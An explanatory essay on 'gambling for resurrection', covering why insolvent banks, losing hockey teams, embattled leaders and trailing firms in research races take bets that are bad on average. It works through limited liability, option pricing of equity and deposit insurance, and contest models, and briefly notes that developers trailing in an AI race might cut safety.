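# Gambling for resurrection: why competitors who are losing and shielded from loss take large risks

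## What does it mean to gamble for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet that is bad on average because it offers the only good chance of escaping failure. Economists developed the idea to explain why failing banks might make their riskiest investments when they can least afford to lose money. Political scientists later applied it to leaders who prolong or widen wars that are going badly. In each case, the actor is close to failure and would not bear the full consequences of a worse failure. A ruinous loss is therefore little worse for the actor than a moderate one, while a large gain would prevent failure.

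Ice hockey provides a clear and well-measured case. A team that trails by a goal late in a game can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. The coach Art Ross is traditionally credited with trying this first, in a 1931 playoff game that his Boston Bruins were losing 1–0 with a minute left. Nobody scored again, and Boston lost. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated how the move changes both teams' chances of scoring, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL). With both goalkeepers in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team pulls its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.18% but its opponent's rises to 2.58%, so on average the team falls further behind.

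The league, however, awards points for results. A win earns two points and a loss in regulation earns none. A tie at the end of regulation is worth about 1.5, because the overtime winner gets two points and the loser gets one. A team that is losing by one goal still gets zero if it concedes another and loses by two, but if it scores, it ties the game. Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps and found that a team should pull its goalkeeper with 5:40 left if it is one goal down and with 11:40 left if it is two down. (The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* quotes 6:10 for a one-goal deficit from the same paper, presumably from a different version.)

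Four terms help apply this case to banks and governments. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Over ten seconds, pulling the goalkeeper has an expected value of minus 0.014 goals, compared with zero for leaving him in. Spread, or variance, is how widely the possible outcomes lie around that average, and an empty net widens it because goals at both ends become more likely. A convex payoff is a reward that rises faster on the upside than it falls on the downside, so its holder gains from wider spread. A team that is one goal down has a convex payoff because scoring another goal is worth 1.5 points to it, while conceding another loses it no points. Limited liability is a rule or circumstance that caps what an actor can lose, so that further losses fall on others. The term comes from company law, under which shareholders can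 lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts.

A trailing team can give up some average performance to get more spread in its results. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, treats how much to give up as the central problem for any team facing a much stronger opponent, and derives a way to calculate it when each play is independent of the last. A team in the lead has the opposite aim and may accept a lower average to reduce the spread. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) describes a team protecting a three-point lead in the final seconds. It should generally foul on purpose, because this gives the opponent two free throws but removes the three-point shot that could tie the game.

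### Who has the shield, and who pays

Three quite different situations go by the name of gambling for resurrection, and they differ most in who ends up with the losses.

The original case is the owner of an insolvent firm, one whose debts exceed the value of its assets. Many American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, which took insured deposits and lent mainly for housing, became insolvent after interest rates surged between 1979 and 1981. Brumbaugh, Carron and Litan (1989), in *Cleaning Up the Depository Institutions Mess*, count 468 insolvent thrifts, with $126 billion in assets, still operating at the end of 1986. The federal agency that insured their deposits, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), did not have the money to close them.

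Romer and Weingast (1991) explain in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* that if a risky investment failed, the owner lost little or nothing, because the thrift was already worth less than nothing. The FSLIC and, behind it, taxpayers bore the new loss. If the investment succeeded, the thrift might become solvent again, and the owner kept the gain. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, notes that creditors and guarantors typically guard against this by insisting on a right to call in their loans or take over an insolvent borrower unless its shareholders put in new money. Insured depositors had little reason to insist on such a right, and the insurer often held back.

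Such an owner also had little hope of recovering through cautious investment. Garcia (1988), in *The FSLIC Is “Broke” in More Ways Than One*, explains that a solvent thrift makes money on its lending whenever the rate it earns on assets exceeds the rate it pays on debts. An insolvent thrift has fewer assets than debts, so the ratio of the first rate to the second must exceed the ratio of debts to assets. A thrift that has $90 of assets for every $100 of deposits and pays 8% interest must earn almost 8.9% on its assets just to stop losing money. The required return rises as debts grow relative to assets, and in an efficient market higher returns come only with higher risk.

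A contestant who is behind is shielded in a different way. The scoring rule, rather than an insurer, caps a hockey team's losses by treating every defeat alike, apart from a season-long tiebreaker on goal difference. Losing 3–1 instead of 2–1 hurts the team's pride but hardly affects anyone else. This is more true of sport than of contests in general. When a company rushes an untested product to market to overtake a rival, a failure may harm customers while leaving the company no worse off than the defeat it already expected.

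Another example is a leader who will lose office if the present course continues. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models leaders who care only about staying in power, which depends on how a war or crisis turns out. Removal is the worst that can happen to them, so a catastrophic defeat is no worse for them than a disappointing settlement if either would end in removal. Soldiers and citizens bear the extra harm from the defeat. Leaders are less protected where defeat also puts them at risk of prison or death, which the model leaves out.

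### Telling a gamble from other risks

Many risky choices are not gambles for resurrection. The actor may like risk, misjudge the odds, or have found a good investment whose results vary a lot. A useful test is whether the same actor would refuse the same bet if ahead or solvent.

In the last ten seconds of a hockey game, a team should pull its goalkeeper only if it is behind. With Asness and Brown's scoring rates and points values, the move raises the expected return for a team one goal down from about 0.010 to 0.018 points. It cuts the expected return for a level team from 1.494 to 1.467, and for a team one goal up from 1.997 to 1.987, even though the players and the odds are the same. Under the strategy that Asness and Brown recommend, the goalkeeper goes back in as soon as the score is level.

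A taste for risk would not produce that pattern, because an actor who enjoyed risk would take the bet whether winning or losing. Goemans and Fey explicitly do not assume that leaders enjoy risk. In their account, the rules for keeping office lead the same person to seek risk when the likely outcome is bad and avoid it when the likely outcome is good. According to Garcia, managers of solvent thrifts similarly tend to be careful because they have jobs and money at stake, while managers of insolvent thrifts expect the regulator to remove them anyway unless the firm recovers.

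Misjudged odds are harder to rule out. An actor who overrates a bet will usually overrate it when ahead as well, and better information should correct the error. Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction does not look like this kind of error. Goemans and Fey argue that German leaders wanted a tolerable peace so badly that they went ahead knowing the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. But desperation can also make an actor overestimate its chances. The mistake then appears only when the actor is behind, so comparing its choices when ahead and behind will not distinguish the mistake from a deliberate gamble. We then need evidence of what the actor believed at the time, which is why Goemans and Fey back their model with a detailed study of the German decision.

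A sound but risky investment is one that an owner would make even if they bore all the losses as well as collecting the gains. A solvent firm will often accept such an investment, but if its managers are as careful as Garcia supposes, they will turn down some bets that are good on average. So if a firm would refuse a bet when solvent, that strongly suggests the bet is a gamble for resurrection but doesn't prove it. We also need to check that the bet is bad on average once everyone's losses are counted.

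That check depends on the unit used to measure outcomes. Commentators often use pulling the goalkeeper as a metaphor for desperation, but Asness and Brown object that the move reduces the risk of losing when measured in standings points, and they call it "an insurance move". They are right about hockey, where teams play for points and the extra goals harm nobody outside the game. Their defence does not carry over to a thrift. An owner who measures success by the chance of saving the firm may also be choosing sensibly, but the insurer bears the dollar losses if the bet fails. In both cases the gamble can be rational for the person who makes it, but it becomes a problem for others when they have to cover the losses.

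### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than the phrase. In a 1982 article and a 1983 book, the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn worked out how limited liability affects risk-taking. He called this the BLOOS rule, after the saying that you can't get blood out of a stone. His summary, *The BLOOS Rule/Gamble for Resurrection*, now uses both names.

American writers on the thrift crisis used several images before "gambling for resurrection" became the usual term. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, divided the industry into "the living and the living dead". Later that year Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, described hundreds of insolvent institutions that accounting tricks and lenient regulators kept open in a "zombie" state. A bank that is allowed to keep operating although its debts exceed the true value of its assets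 is still called a zombie bank. Garcia wrote in 1988 of thrifts that "go for broke", and Kane in 1989 of "endgame gambles". Brumbaugh and colleagues came close to the modern term in 1989, when they wrote that insolvent thrifts had reason to "bet the bank" every day, since extraordinary gains "could bring a dead institution back to life".

Romer and Weingast used the phrase "gambling for resurrection" in a chapter prepared for a May 1990 conference and published in January 1991. They put it in quotation marks and treated it as already in use, so they probably did not coin it, and its origin remains unclear. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, extended its use from banking to war. They studied a head of state who knows more about a foreign intervention than the citizens who must judge it. Goemans and Fey later argued that this information gap is not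 necessary, since even a leader whom everyone fully understands can have reason to gamble.

By 2019 the term had been standard in banking for decades, but the behaviour had come into doubt. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) examined American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that the average distressed bank shrank and reduced its risk. Losing hockey coaches also tend to be cautious. Asness and Brown recommend pulling the goalkeeper minutes earlier than NHL teams do, which according to the Spokesman-Review was with an average of 1:13 left in the game in the 2013–14 season and 1:37 by March 2021.

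So an actor with a reason to gamble may still choose not to. Much depends on how fully it is shielded from loss, how far behind it has fallen, and whether catching up still looks possible or giving up looks better. The same questions apply to companies and states that trail their rivals in developing artificial intelligence. Such a competitor might cut safety, meaning that it skips tests or precautions to move faster and accepts a higher chance of an accident. It might also stay careful, copy the leader or drop out. Its choice depends on who would bear the losses from an accident, how much it would mind a rival's victory, and what regulators, insurers or the rivals themselves do to change the risks and rewards.

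## Why does a cap on losses make a bad bet attractive?

A cap on losses changes what an owner receives when a firm settles its accounts. Suppose the firm has assets worth V and owes D. Creditors have the first claim, so the owner gets max(V − D, 0), which is V − D if the assets exceed the debts and zero otherwise, and creditors get the rest.

Suppose a firm has assets of 90 and debts of 100, and its owner can make a bet that gains 40 with probability 0.2 and loses 40 with probability 0.8. The assets end up at 130 one time in five and at 50 otherwise, so their average value falls from 90 to 66. If the owner refuses the bet, the creditors take all 90. If the owner accepts and wins, the creditors take 100 and the owner keeps 30. Accepting therefore gives the owner an expected payoff of 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with zero for refusing.

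An owner with assets of 120 would turn down the same bet, because refusing leaves 20 for certain, while accepting gives a one-in-five chance of 60, worth 12 on average.

| Assets before the bet | Choice | Average assets afterwards | Owner's expected payoff | Creditors' expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Refuse | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 90 | Accept | 66 | 6 | 60 |
| 120 | Refuse | 120 | 20 | 100 |
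| 120 | Accept | 96 | 12 | 84 |

The bet reduces the value of either firm by 24. In the weaker firm, the creditors lose 30 and the owner gains 6. In the stronger firm, the owner bears 8 of the loss, enough to make the bet unattractive.

The owner of a solvent firm with assets of 105 also gambles, because the owner has only 5 to lose and a one-in-five chance of ending up with 45. This bet benefits the owner whenever the assets are worth between 60 and 110. Below 60, even a win would not cover the debts, so the owner would need a bigger bet. For the same reason, a bet that could gain only 10 would be useless to the owner of the firm with assets of 90. A wider spread of outcomes helps the owner only if some of them would leave money over after the debts are paid.

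Jensen and Meckling (1976) show in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* that an owner gains from switching to a riskier project whenever the creditors' claim loses more value than the firm as a whole does (here, 30 against 24). They compare the owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a very small stake of their own.

According to Noe and Smith's *The Buck Stops Where?*, the owners of Tri-State Paving, a small Californian contractor near bankruptcy, drove to Las Vegas and gambled with the company's liquid assets. A win could have let them keep the firm, and they would have been no worse off after a loss than they already expected to be. Their creditors took legal action.

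### Equity and deposit insurance as options

Few business decisions have just two outcomes and known odds. Option theory can be used to value the owner's position when the firm's assets could end up at any of a wide range of values. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price. When it expires, it is worth the asset's value minus that price, or zero if the asset is worth less than the price. The owner of an indebted firm has the same payoff, with the debt as the fixed price. Black and Scholes (1973) write in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* that creditors in effect own the firm's assets but have given the stockholders an option to buy them back by repaying the debt.

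Their formula for the value of the equity, E, is

E = V·N(d₁) − D·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here T is the number of years until the debt falls due and r is the interest rate. The volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the assets' value. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The formula assumes that the assets' value follows a continuous random walk with constant volatility, that the firm pays no dividends before the debt falls due, and that investors can trade without costs.

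The table applies the formula to the firm with assets of 90 and debts of 100, with one year to go and no interest.

| Volatility | Value of the owner's equity | Value of the creditors' claim | Value of a guarantee that creditors get 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 89.97 | 10.03 |
| 20% | 3.59 | 86.41 | 13.59 |
| 40% | 10.57 | 79.43 | 20.57 |

The assets in every row have the same market value today and differ only in volatility. At 5% volatility the firm has almost no chance of recovering within the year, so the equity is nearly worthless. At 40% the equity is worth about 10.6, and that gain comes entirely from the creditors.

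Owners of solvent firms also gain from a wider spread of outcomes. With assets of 120, the same increase in volatility, from 5% to 40%, raises the value of the equity from 20.0 to 29.2. But the owner of the insolvent firm would destroy far more value to get that increase. That owner would break even if it reduced the value of the assets from 90 to about 35, a loss of about 55, while the owner of the solvent firm would refuse it if the loss were more than about 13.

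Jensen and Meckling used the option formula to study a firm's owner who breaks a promise to bondholders. The owner promises to take the safer of two equally valuable projects, sells the bonds at a price that reflects this, and then takes the riskier one. This transfers value from the bonds to the shares. Galai and Masulis (1976), in *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, likewise showed that unanticipated changes in a firm's assets or financing can affect its shareholders and creditors differently.

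Deposit insurance is an option too. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, and Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, used option pricing to value the insurer's guarantee as a put. Ruud (2007), in *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee*, a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, explains that an insolvent bank can in effect sell its assets to the insurer for the amount of its insured deposits. The last column of the table gives the value of this right. If the firm is a bank and all its creditors are insured depositors, they get their 100 whatever the bank does. Moving from 5% to 40% volatility then takes about 10.5 from the insurer and gives it to the owner. (The method works for other guarantees as well. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*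 applies it to crypto tokens that are meant to hold a fixed value.)

Unlike an ordinary seller of put options, the insurer can end the arrangement early by closing the bank. Ruud points out that if the insurer could monitor a bank accurately and continuously, the guarantee would cost almost nothing, because the insurer would close the bank as soon as it became insolvent. In practice, examiners visit only periodically and can misjudge what the assets are worth. Ruud's model assumes that a bank's liabilities exceed its assets by 9% on average by the time regulators close it.

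Ruud also assumes that banks in the model gamble for resurrection by raising the volatility of their assets by 60% when they become undercapitalised. Ruud chose this figure to make the model's failure rate match the default rates of similarly rated firms, not by measuring what banks do, and warns that nobody can estimate it with much confidence.

### Why a cautious owner may gamble too

So far the owner has cared only about the average payoff, but many owners are risk-averse and would turn down even a fair bet if the stakes were high. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet prove that a risk-averse firm choosing how much to invest in a risky project always takes more risk under limited liability than under full liability. They also prove that the firm invests the largest amount it can when its value is below a certain threshold.

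Suppose a firm owes 100 and can stake up to 40 on a fair coin toss. The owner values a payoff at its square root, so each extra unit of money matters less than the last.

- With assets of 120, refusing is worth √20, or about 4.5. Staking the full 40 gives an even chance of 60, which is worth ½√60, or about 3.9. Smaller stakes are no better than refusing, so the owner bets nothing.
- With assets of 110, refusing is worth √10, or about 3.2, while staking the full 40 is worth ½√50, or about 3.5. The owner bets everything.
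- With assets of 90, refusing is worth zero. The owner has nothing left to be cautious about and again bets everything.

When assets fall to about 113, the owner switches directly from betting nothing to betting the maximum. Once losing would wipe out the owner's share anyway, a larger stake increases the prize without increasing the owner's loss. A modest injection of capital may therefore achieve little. Raising the assets from 90 to 105, for example, would leave this owner betting the full 40. Gollier and colleagues similarly find in *Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability*, an earlier version of the work, that more equity does not necessarily reduce risk-taking.

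Sinn's BLOOS rule rests on the same fact, that nobody can lose more than they have. *Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance* (Sinn, 1982) applies the rule to ordinary people, whose wealth cannot fall below a minimum that society guarantees. Others bear any further losses, so a person who dislikes risk may behave as if they liked it.

A cap on losses may lead even careful people to decline liability insurance at a fair price. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage. A fair premium would be $50,000. Without insurance, this person can lose at most $100,000, so their expected loss is only $5,000. Most of the premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. Sinn gives the example of Californian doctors, many of whom dropped their malpractice insurance in the early 1970s after courts greatly increased awards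 and premiums rose to match. Sinn also suggests that many countries make some kinds of liability insurance compulsory because people would otherwise decline it for this reason.

### Why don't lenders prevent it?

The main objection to this argument is that lenders can anticipate the gamble. Jensen and Meckling themselves point out that bondholders who expect the owner to choose the riskier project will pay only what the bonds are worth under that project. The owner then bears the cost of the gamble in advance.

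In an example from Noe and Smith, a firm's expected cash flow is 500 under its current policy and 460 under a riskier one. If the firm already owes 700, switching to the riskier policy raises the value of its equity from 40 to 60. But if it still has to borrow 460 to get started, lenders who foresee the switch will demand a promise to repay 900, the most the firm could earn. That leaves nothing for the shareholders, who must find the money elsewhere or give up the project.

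Owners who need to borrow have good reason to make a believable promise not to gamble. They can accept covenants, loan conditions that might limit dividends or further borrowing. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, add two other safeguards from earlier research: building a good reputation with lenders and borrowing for short periods.

These safeguards seem to matter. When a firm breaks a covenant, its lenders gain the right to demand repayment, which gives them a strong say in how the firm is run. According to the research reviewed in *Creditor control rights and resource allocation within firms* (2026), such firms adopt more conservative financial policies and cut investment. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, used a natural experiment in which outside events changed firms' debt burdens, and found that firms reduced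 the risk of their investments as they approached distress. The reduction was most common among firms with short-term debt, bank loans and tight covenants. We would expect this if lenders were restraining owners, but Jensen and Meckling note that managers who expect to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may also avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

Covenants can't cover everything. Jensen and Meckling argue that a complete set would have to be so detailed that the lenders would practically be managing the firm. Noe and Smith give the example of a firm that saves money by hiring mediocre risk managers, who can handle routine problems but not a crisis. This raises profits in most years but also raises the chance of a huge loss, and a lender would struggle to write a covenant against such hiring. Preventing every risky project wouldn't be good either. Noe and Smith point out that firms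 may invest too little in innovation because others can copy the results, and limited liability may partly make up for this by encouraging firms to take risks.

The objection is weakest when those who would bear the loss cannot set terms that reflect the risk. Sinn (2001), in *Risk Taking, Limited Liability and the Competition of Bank Regulators*, describes several ways this can happen. For example, lenders may already have committed their money under a contract that leaves the owner free to gamble, so foreseeing the gamble no longer helps them, as Tri-State's creditors discovered. Sinn doubts this matters much for banks, because they borrow so often that well-informed lenders could keep adjusting their terms.

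Sinn sees lenders' lack of information as the bigger problem in banking. Lenders know roughly how often banks fail, and they charge enough interest to cover the average loss, but they cannot tell a careful bank from a reckless one. A careful bank therefore pays the same interest rate as its rivals but repays its lenders more often, which lowers its expected profit. All the banks may take too much risk as a result, even though lenders charge for it.

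Insured depositors have little reason to find out. The insurer could charge the bank instead, but Noe and Smith report that even fairly priced deposit insurance does not remove the incentive to gamble. The option table helps explain why. A premium of 10.03 would be fair for the bank with assets of 90 at 5% volatility, but once the bank has paid it, the owner still gains about 10.5 by moving to 40%. To remove that gain, the insurer would have to raise the premium as soon as the bank took more risk, or stop the bank from taking it.

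Some of the people at risk have no contract with the firm. Sinn's examples include people who might be harmed by an accident at a nuclear power station or a chemical plant. They have not lent the firm anything, so they cannot charge it more interest or write a covenant, and there are too many of them to negotiate as a group. If an accident does more damage than the firm can pay for, they bear the rest of the loss.

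## Why does being behind in a contest have a similar effect, and when does the laggard give up instead?

When the winner takes the whole prize, as in hockey, a crushing defeat is no worse than a narrow one. The laggard, the competitor currently behind, can therefore gain from a bad bet even if it has no debts.

Suppose the final difference between two contestants' scores follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the laggard is expected to lose by d points. The laggard then wins with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the same function as N in the option formula. If d is 10 and σ is 5, the laggard wins 2.3% of the time. A bolder strategy that increases σ to 20 raises the chance to 30.9%. Even if that strategy lowers the laggard's score by 5 points on average, the laggard wins 22.7% of the time.

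This laggard would give up as many as 30 points on average for the wider spread. For a contestant d points behind, increasing the spread from σ₁ to σ₂ improves the chance of winning if it lowers the average result by less than d(σ₂/σ₁ − 1) points, so a contestant that is further behind will accept worse bets. The leader has the opposite incentive. With a lead of 10 points, it wins 97.7% of the time if σ is 5 but only 69.1% if σ is 20. It would give up as many as 7.5 points on average to reduce the spread from 20 to 5.

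At a gap of 60 points, even a spread of 20 gives the laggard only a 0.1% chance. The bold strategy is still better than the cautious one, but almost any cost of competing makes quitting better than either. If competing costs 1% of the prize's value, the laggard should quit once it is about 47 points behind, or about 12 points behind if the bold strategy isn't available. Laggards with a risky option are therefore more likely to make bad bets, but they also stay in the contest longer.

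In the best-known economic model of contests, from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), workers cannot choose how widely their output varies. Two workers compete for a winner's prize and a smaller loser's prize, and the one with the higher output wins, whatever the margin. Each works harder when the difference between the prizes is larger, because effort raises the chance of winning. The two start level, so neither has a laggard's reason to want more variable output.

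### Risk in a long race

In a race with many rounds, contestants must also consider how a bet will affect their position in the next round. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader of an endless race still chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) reaches a similar result for two-stage innovations. The leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that take the same effort on average.

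*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models a contest in which both players can change at every moment how widely the gap between them varies, but not its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. The result depends on payoffs having a floor and a ceiling, because a leader near the ceiling has little to gain and a lot to lose, while a laggard near the floor has little more to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern of risk-taking among its participants.

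Under a further condition, both players take risks while neither is far ahead, and one soon becomes dominant. Both can benefit from this only if they earn more in total when one is ahead than when they are level. Two evenly matched firms, for example, might fight a price war that would end once one dominated the market. In a costless contest for a fixed prize, the risks could not benefit both players, because anything one gained the other would lose.

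A laggard can also widen the spread of possible outcomes by doing something different from the leader, even if its choice is no riskier than the leader's. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) gives the example of two laboratories with fixed budgets, each choosing which ceramic to work on to develop a better superconductor. If both choose the same material, they succeed or fail together, because success depends only on whether the material works.

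Suppose material A works with probability 0.5 and material B with probability 0.4. If both laboratories choose A, the gap between them cannot change. If the laggard switches to B, there is a 20% chance that only the laggard succeeds and gains a step, and a 30% chance that only the leader succeeds and moves a step further ahead. The laggard loses a tenth of a step on average, but it now has a chance of catching up.

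The leader wants to copy the laggard, and the laggard wants to avoid this. Since they choose at the same time, each has to be unpredictable. If the materials are equally promising, both competitors choose each material with equal odds. If A is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half the time, so the leader's advantage tends to grow.

Cabral proves this only when the two paths are almost equally promising, because both players will choose A if it is much better. The main version of the result also requires the leader to be well ahead. Cabral compares the contest to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leader should "cover" the laggard by sailing much the same course. With more than two boats, the best strategy is far more complicated, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research races.

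### When a small lead ends the race

In all these models the laggard keeps competing. Other models predict discouragement, where the laggard reduces its effort or quits because catching up is too unlikely. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can cause it.

In their simplest model, two firms can race for a patent that is worth pursuing for one of them but not for both. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research, and each firm pays a fixed running cost until it quits. Suppose firm 1 starts slightly earlier and both firms keep going. Firm 1 always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where it would expect a profit even if its rival never quit. From then on firm 1 will certainly stay, and firm 2 can expect only losses.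 Firm 2 foresees this and drops out at the beginning.

This happens even if firm 2 would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery as firm 1. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish between making a lucky discovery and leapfrogging, which means overtaking the leader in the knowledge that makes a discovery likely. Firm 2 stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, and a chance of getting lucky is not enough.

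If research has several stages, a firm that is behind may still leapfrog its rival by making a preliminary discovery first, which can put it so far ahead that the rival quits. Leapfrogging can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model this with firms that can advance one or two steps in each period and see each other's progress only afterwards. Advancing two steps costs more than twice as much as advancing one.

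Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 100. Going slowly costs 4 per period and going fast costs 10. The leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the leader goes slowly, the laggard can tie by going fast and have an even chance of winning. If the leader also goes fast, the laggard loses. In equilibrium, the leader goes fast 80% of the time, while the laggard quits 88% of the time and otherwise goes fast. A laggard two or more steps behind always quits, however valuable the patent is, because it cannot catch up before the leader notices. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress approaches zero, firms compete only when they are level.

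Hidden progress affects leaders too. In *Chasing Contests* (2024), a leader who cannot see the chaser's progress starts work earlier if the chaser plans to keep trying longer, because the chaser is then more likely to have made a breakthrough.

Competitors can become discouraged even when luck affects the result. In *To Fight or to Give Up?*, two players compete until a fixed deadline. Their results depend on effort and luck, and each can see how the other is doing. They try hard while level, but effort collapses soon after one takes the lead, so a larger prize does not necessarily increase their total effort. The players choose how hard to work but not how much risk to take.

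### Gambling before quitting

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) combines the two lines of research by letting a laggard take risks or quit. (A Hail Mary pass is a long, desperate throw in American football.) Two competitors each pay a running cost c while they stay in the race. At every moment, each chooses between a safe action, which makes steady progress, and a risky one, whose progress varies randomly. Whoever is ahead wins the prize P with probability λ per unit of time.

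Liu finds that the laggard takes the risky move as long as it stays in the race, no matter how bad the move is on average. If the laggard played safe, the leader could do the same and keep the gap constant until the leader won, so the laggard would be paying to stay in a race it was certain to lose. Once the gap reaches a critical size, k\*, even the risky move is not worth the running cost, and the laggard quits.

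If the risky move makes as much progress on average as the safe one, Liu's equations give

k\* = σ / √(2(r + λ)) × arccosh[(φ + √(φ² + 8)) / 4]

where σ is the spread of the risky move's progress, r is the interest rate and φ = λP/c measures how profitable the race is. The function arccosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine, which grows only slowly when its input is large.

In the first row of the table below, the prize is worth ten years of running costs, the interest rate is 5% and the leader takes five years to win on average. Progress from the risky move over one year has a standard deviation equal to a year of safe progress. Each other row changes one of these assumptions.

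| Case | Gap at which the laggard quits, in years of safe progress |
|---|---|
| Risky move progresses as fast as the safe one on average | 1.18 |
| Risky move progresses half as fast on average | 1.04 |
| Risky move makes no progress on average | 0.92 |
| Spread is half as wide | 0.59 |
| Prize is twice as large | 2.03 |
| Leader takes one year to win on average | 1.60 |
| Leader takes 18 days to win on average | 0.84 |
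| Loser gets 30% of the winner's prize if still competing at the end | 1.86 |

A laggard that is nine-tenths of a year behind will still try a risky move that makes no progress on average, because the move could let it leapfrog the leader. The spread of possible outcomes matters more than the average, since halving the spread also halves the gap at which the laggard quits. With no spread, the laggard would quit as soon as it fell behind, as in the simplest model by Fudenberg and colleagues.

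Having less time can make the laggard more or less willing to stay. When the leader is likely to win soon, the lead is worth more relative to the cost of competing, which encourages the laggard to stay. But the laggard also has less time to catch up. In the table, the laggard tolerates a larger gap when the leader needs one year than when the leader needs five, but a smaller gap when the leader needs only 18 days.

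The leader sometimes gambles too. In the case in the first row, if the risky move makes up to 17% more progress on average than the safe one, the leader plays safe while its lead is small but takes the risky move once the laggard is close to quitting. At that point, a little more progress would drive the laggard out and make victory certain, and the lead is large enough to survive a setback. Above 17%, both competitors always take the risky move.

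### Trying harder instead

In Liu's model, a laggard who takes the safe action can never catch up, because that action is equally fast for everyone and working harder doesn't speed it up. In practice, a company that is behind might hire more researchers or run more experiments. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, studies firms that choose how much to spend on research, and whose chance of discovery depends on both their current research and their knowledge from past research.

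A firm that already has a lot of knowledge can spend less because that knowledge may produce the discovery anyway. If every unit of knowledge adds equally to the chance of success, the laggard always spends more than the leader and the gap narrows. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the leader starts with one and a half times the long-run level of knowledge and the laggard starts with none. The laggard wins only 14% of the races that end almost immediately, but its higher spending raises this to 28% when longer races are included.

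The result is weaker if knowledge has increasing returns, so that each unit adds more than the last. A laggard with little knowledge may then spend less than the leader at first and try to catch up only later. Doraszelski solved the model with increasing returns for hundreds of combinations of assumptions, and the laggard outspent the leader at every point in only 13% of them. The knowledge gap always narrowed in 68%, partly because firms forget some of what they know and the leader has more to forget.

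Doraszelski reaches a different conclusion from Fudenberg and colleagues partly because they make different assumptions about costs. In Doraszelski's model, a very small research programme costs almost nothing compared with what it adds to the chance of success, so a discouraged firm cuts its spending but never stops. A firm that must pay a large fixed cost to stay in the race has more reason to leave.

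Doraszelski cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives that found more innovation or catch-up effort among firms that were behind. These findings are evidence against the idea that a small lead usually ends a race. But they do not show whether the trailing firms were gambling, since a firm can innovate more without choosing riskier projects. Studies of firms that are still competing may also leave out some that have already quit.

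### What decides between gambling, steady effort and quitting

The laggard's best choice depends largely on how far behind it is and how much time it has. Suppose it is 10 points behind and can either work steadily or gamble for the rest of the contest. Steady work gains an average of 1 point per period, with a standard deviation of 2. Gambling gains nothing on average but has a standard deviation of 5. If luck is independent from one period to the next, the average gain from steady work grows in proportion to the number of periods, while the spread of outcomes under either choice grows only with the square root of that number. The last column assumes that staying in the contest costs 5% of the value of the prize.

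| Periods left | Chance of winning by steady work | Chance of winning by gambling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.1% | 2.3% | Quit |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.9% | Gamble |
| 16 | 77.3% | 30.9% | Work steadily |

Steady work and gambling are equally good with six periods left. A contestant that can switch strategies might therefore work steadily at first and gamble only if it is still behind near the end, much as a losing hockey team pulls its goalkeeper only in the last few minutes.

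The size of the gap matters in a similar way. With 16 periods left, this laggard should work steadily if it is less than about 27 points behind, gamble if it is between 27 and 33 points behind, and quit if it is further behind. In this fairly narrow range, the gap is too large for steady work but not yet hopeless. The range would be wider if competing cost less or the bold strategy's results varied more.

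The effect of a second prize depends on whether the laggard could lose it through a failed gamble. In Liu's model the laggard could not, because the loser gets the second prize as long as it stays until the end. The prize therefore keeps the laggard in the race, and the laggard continues to gamble.

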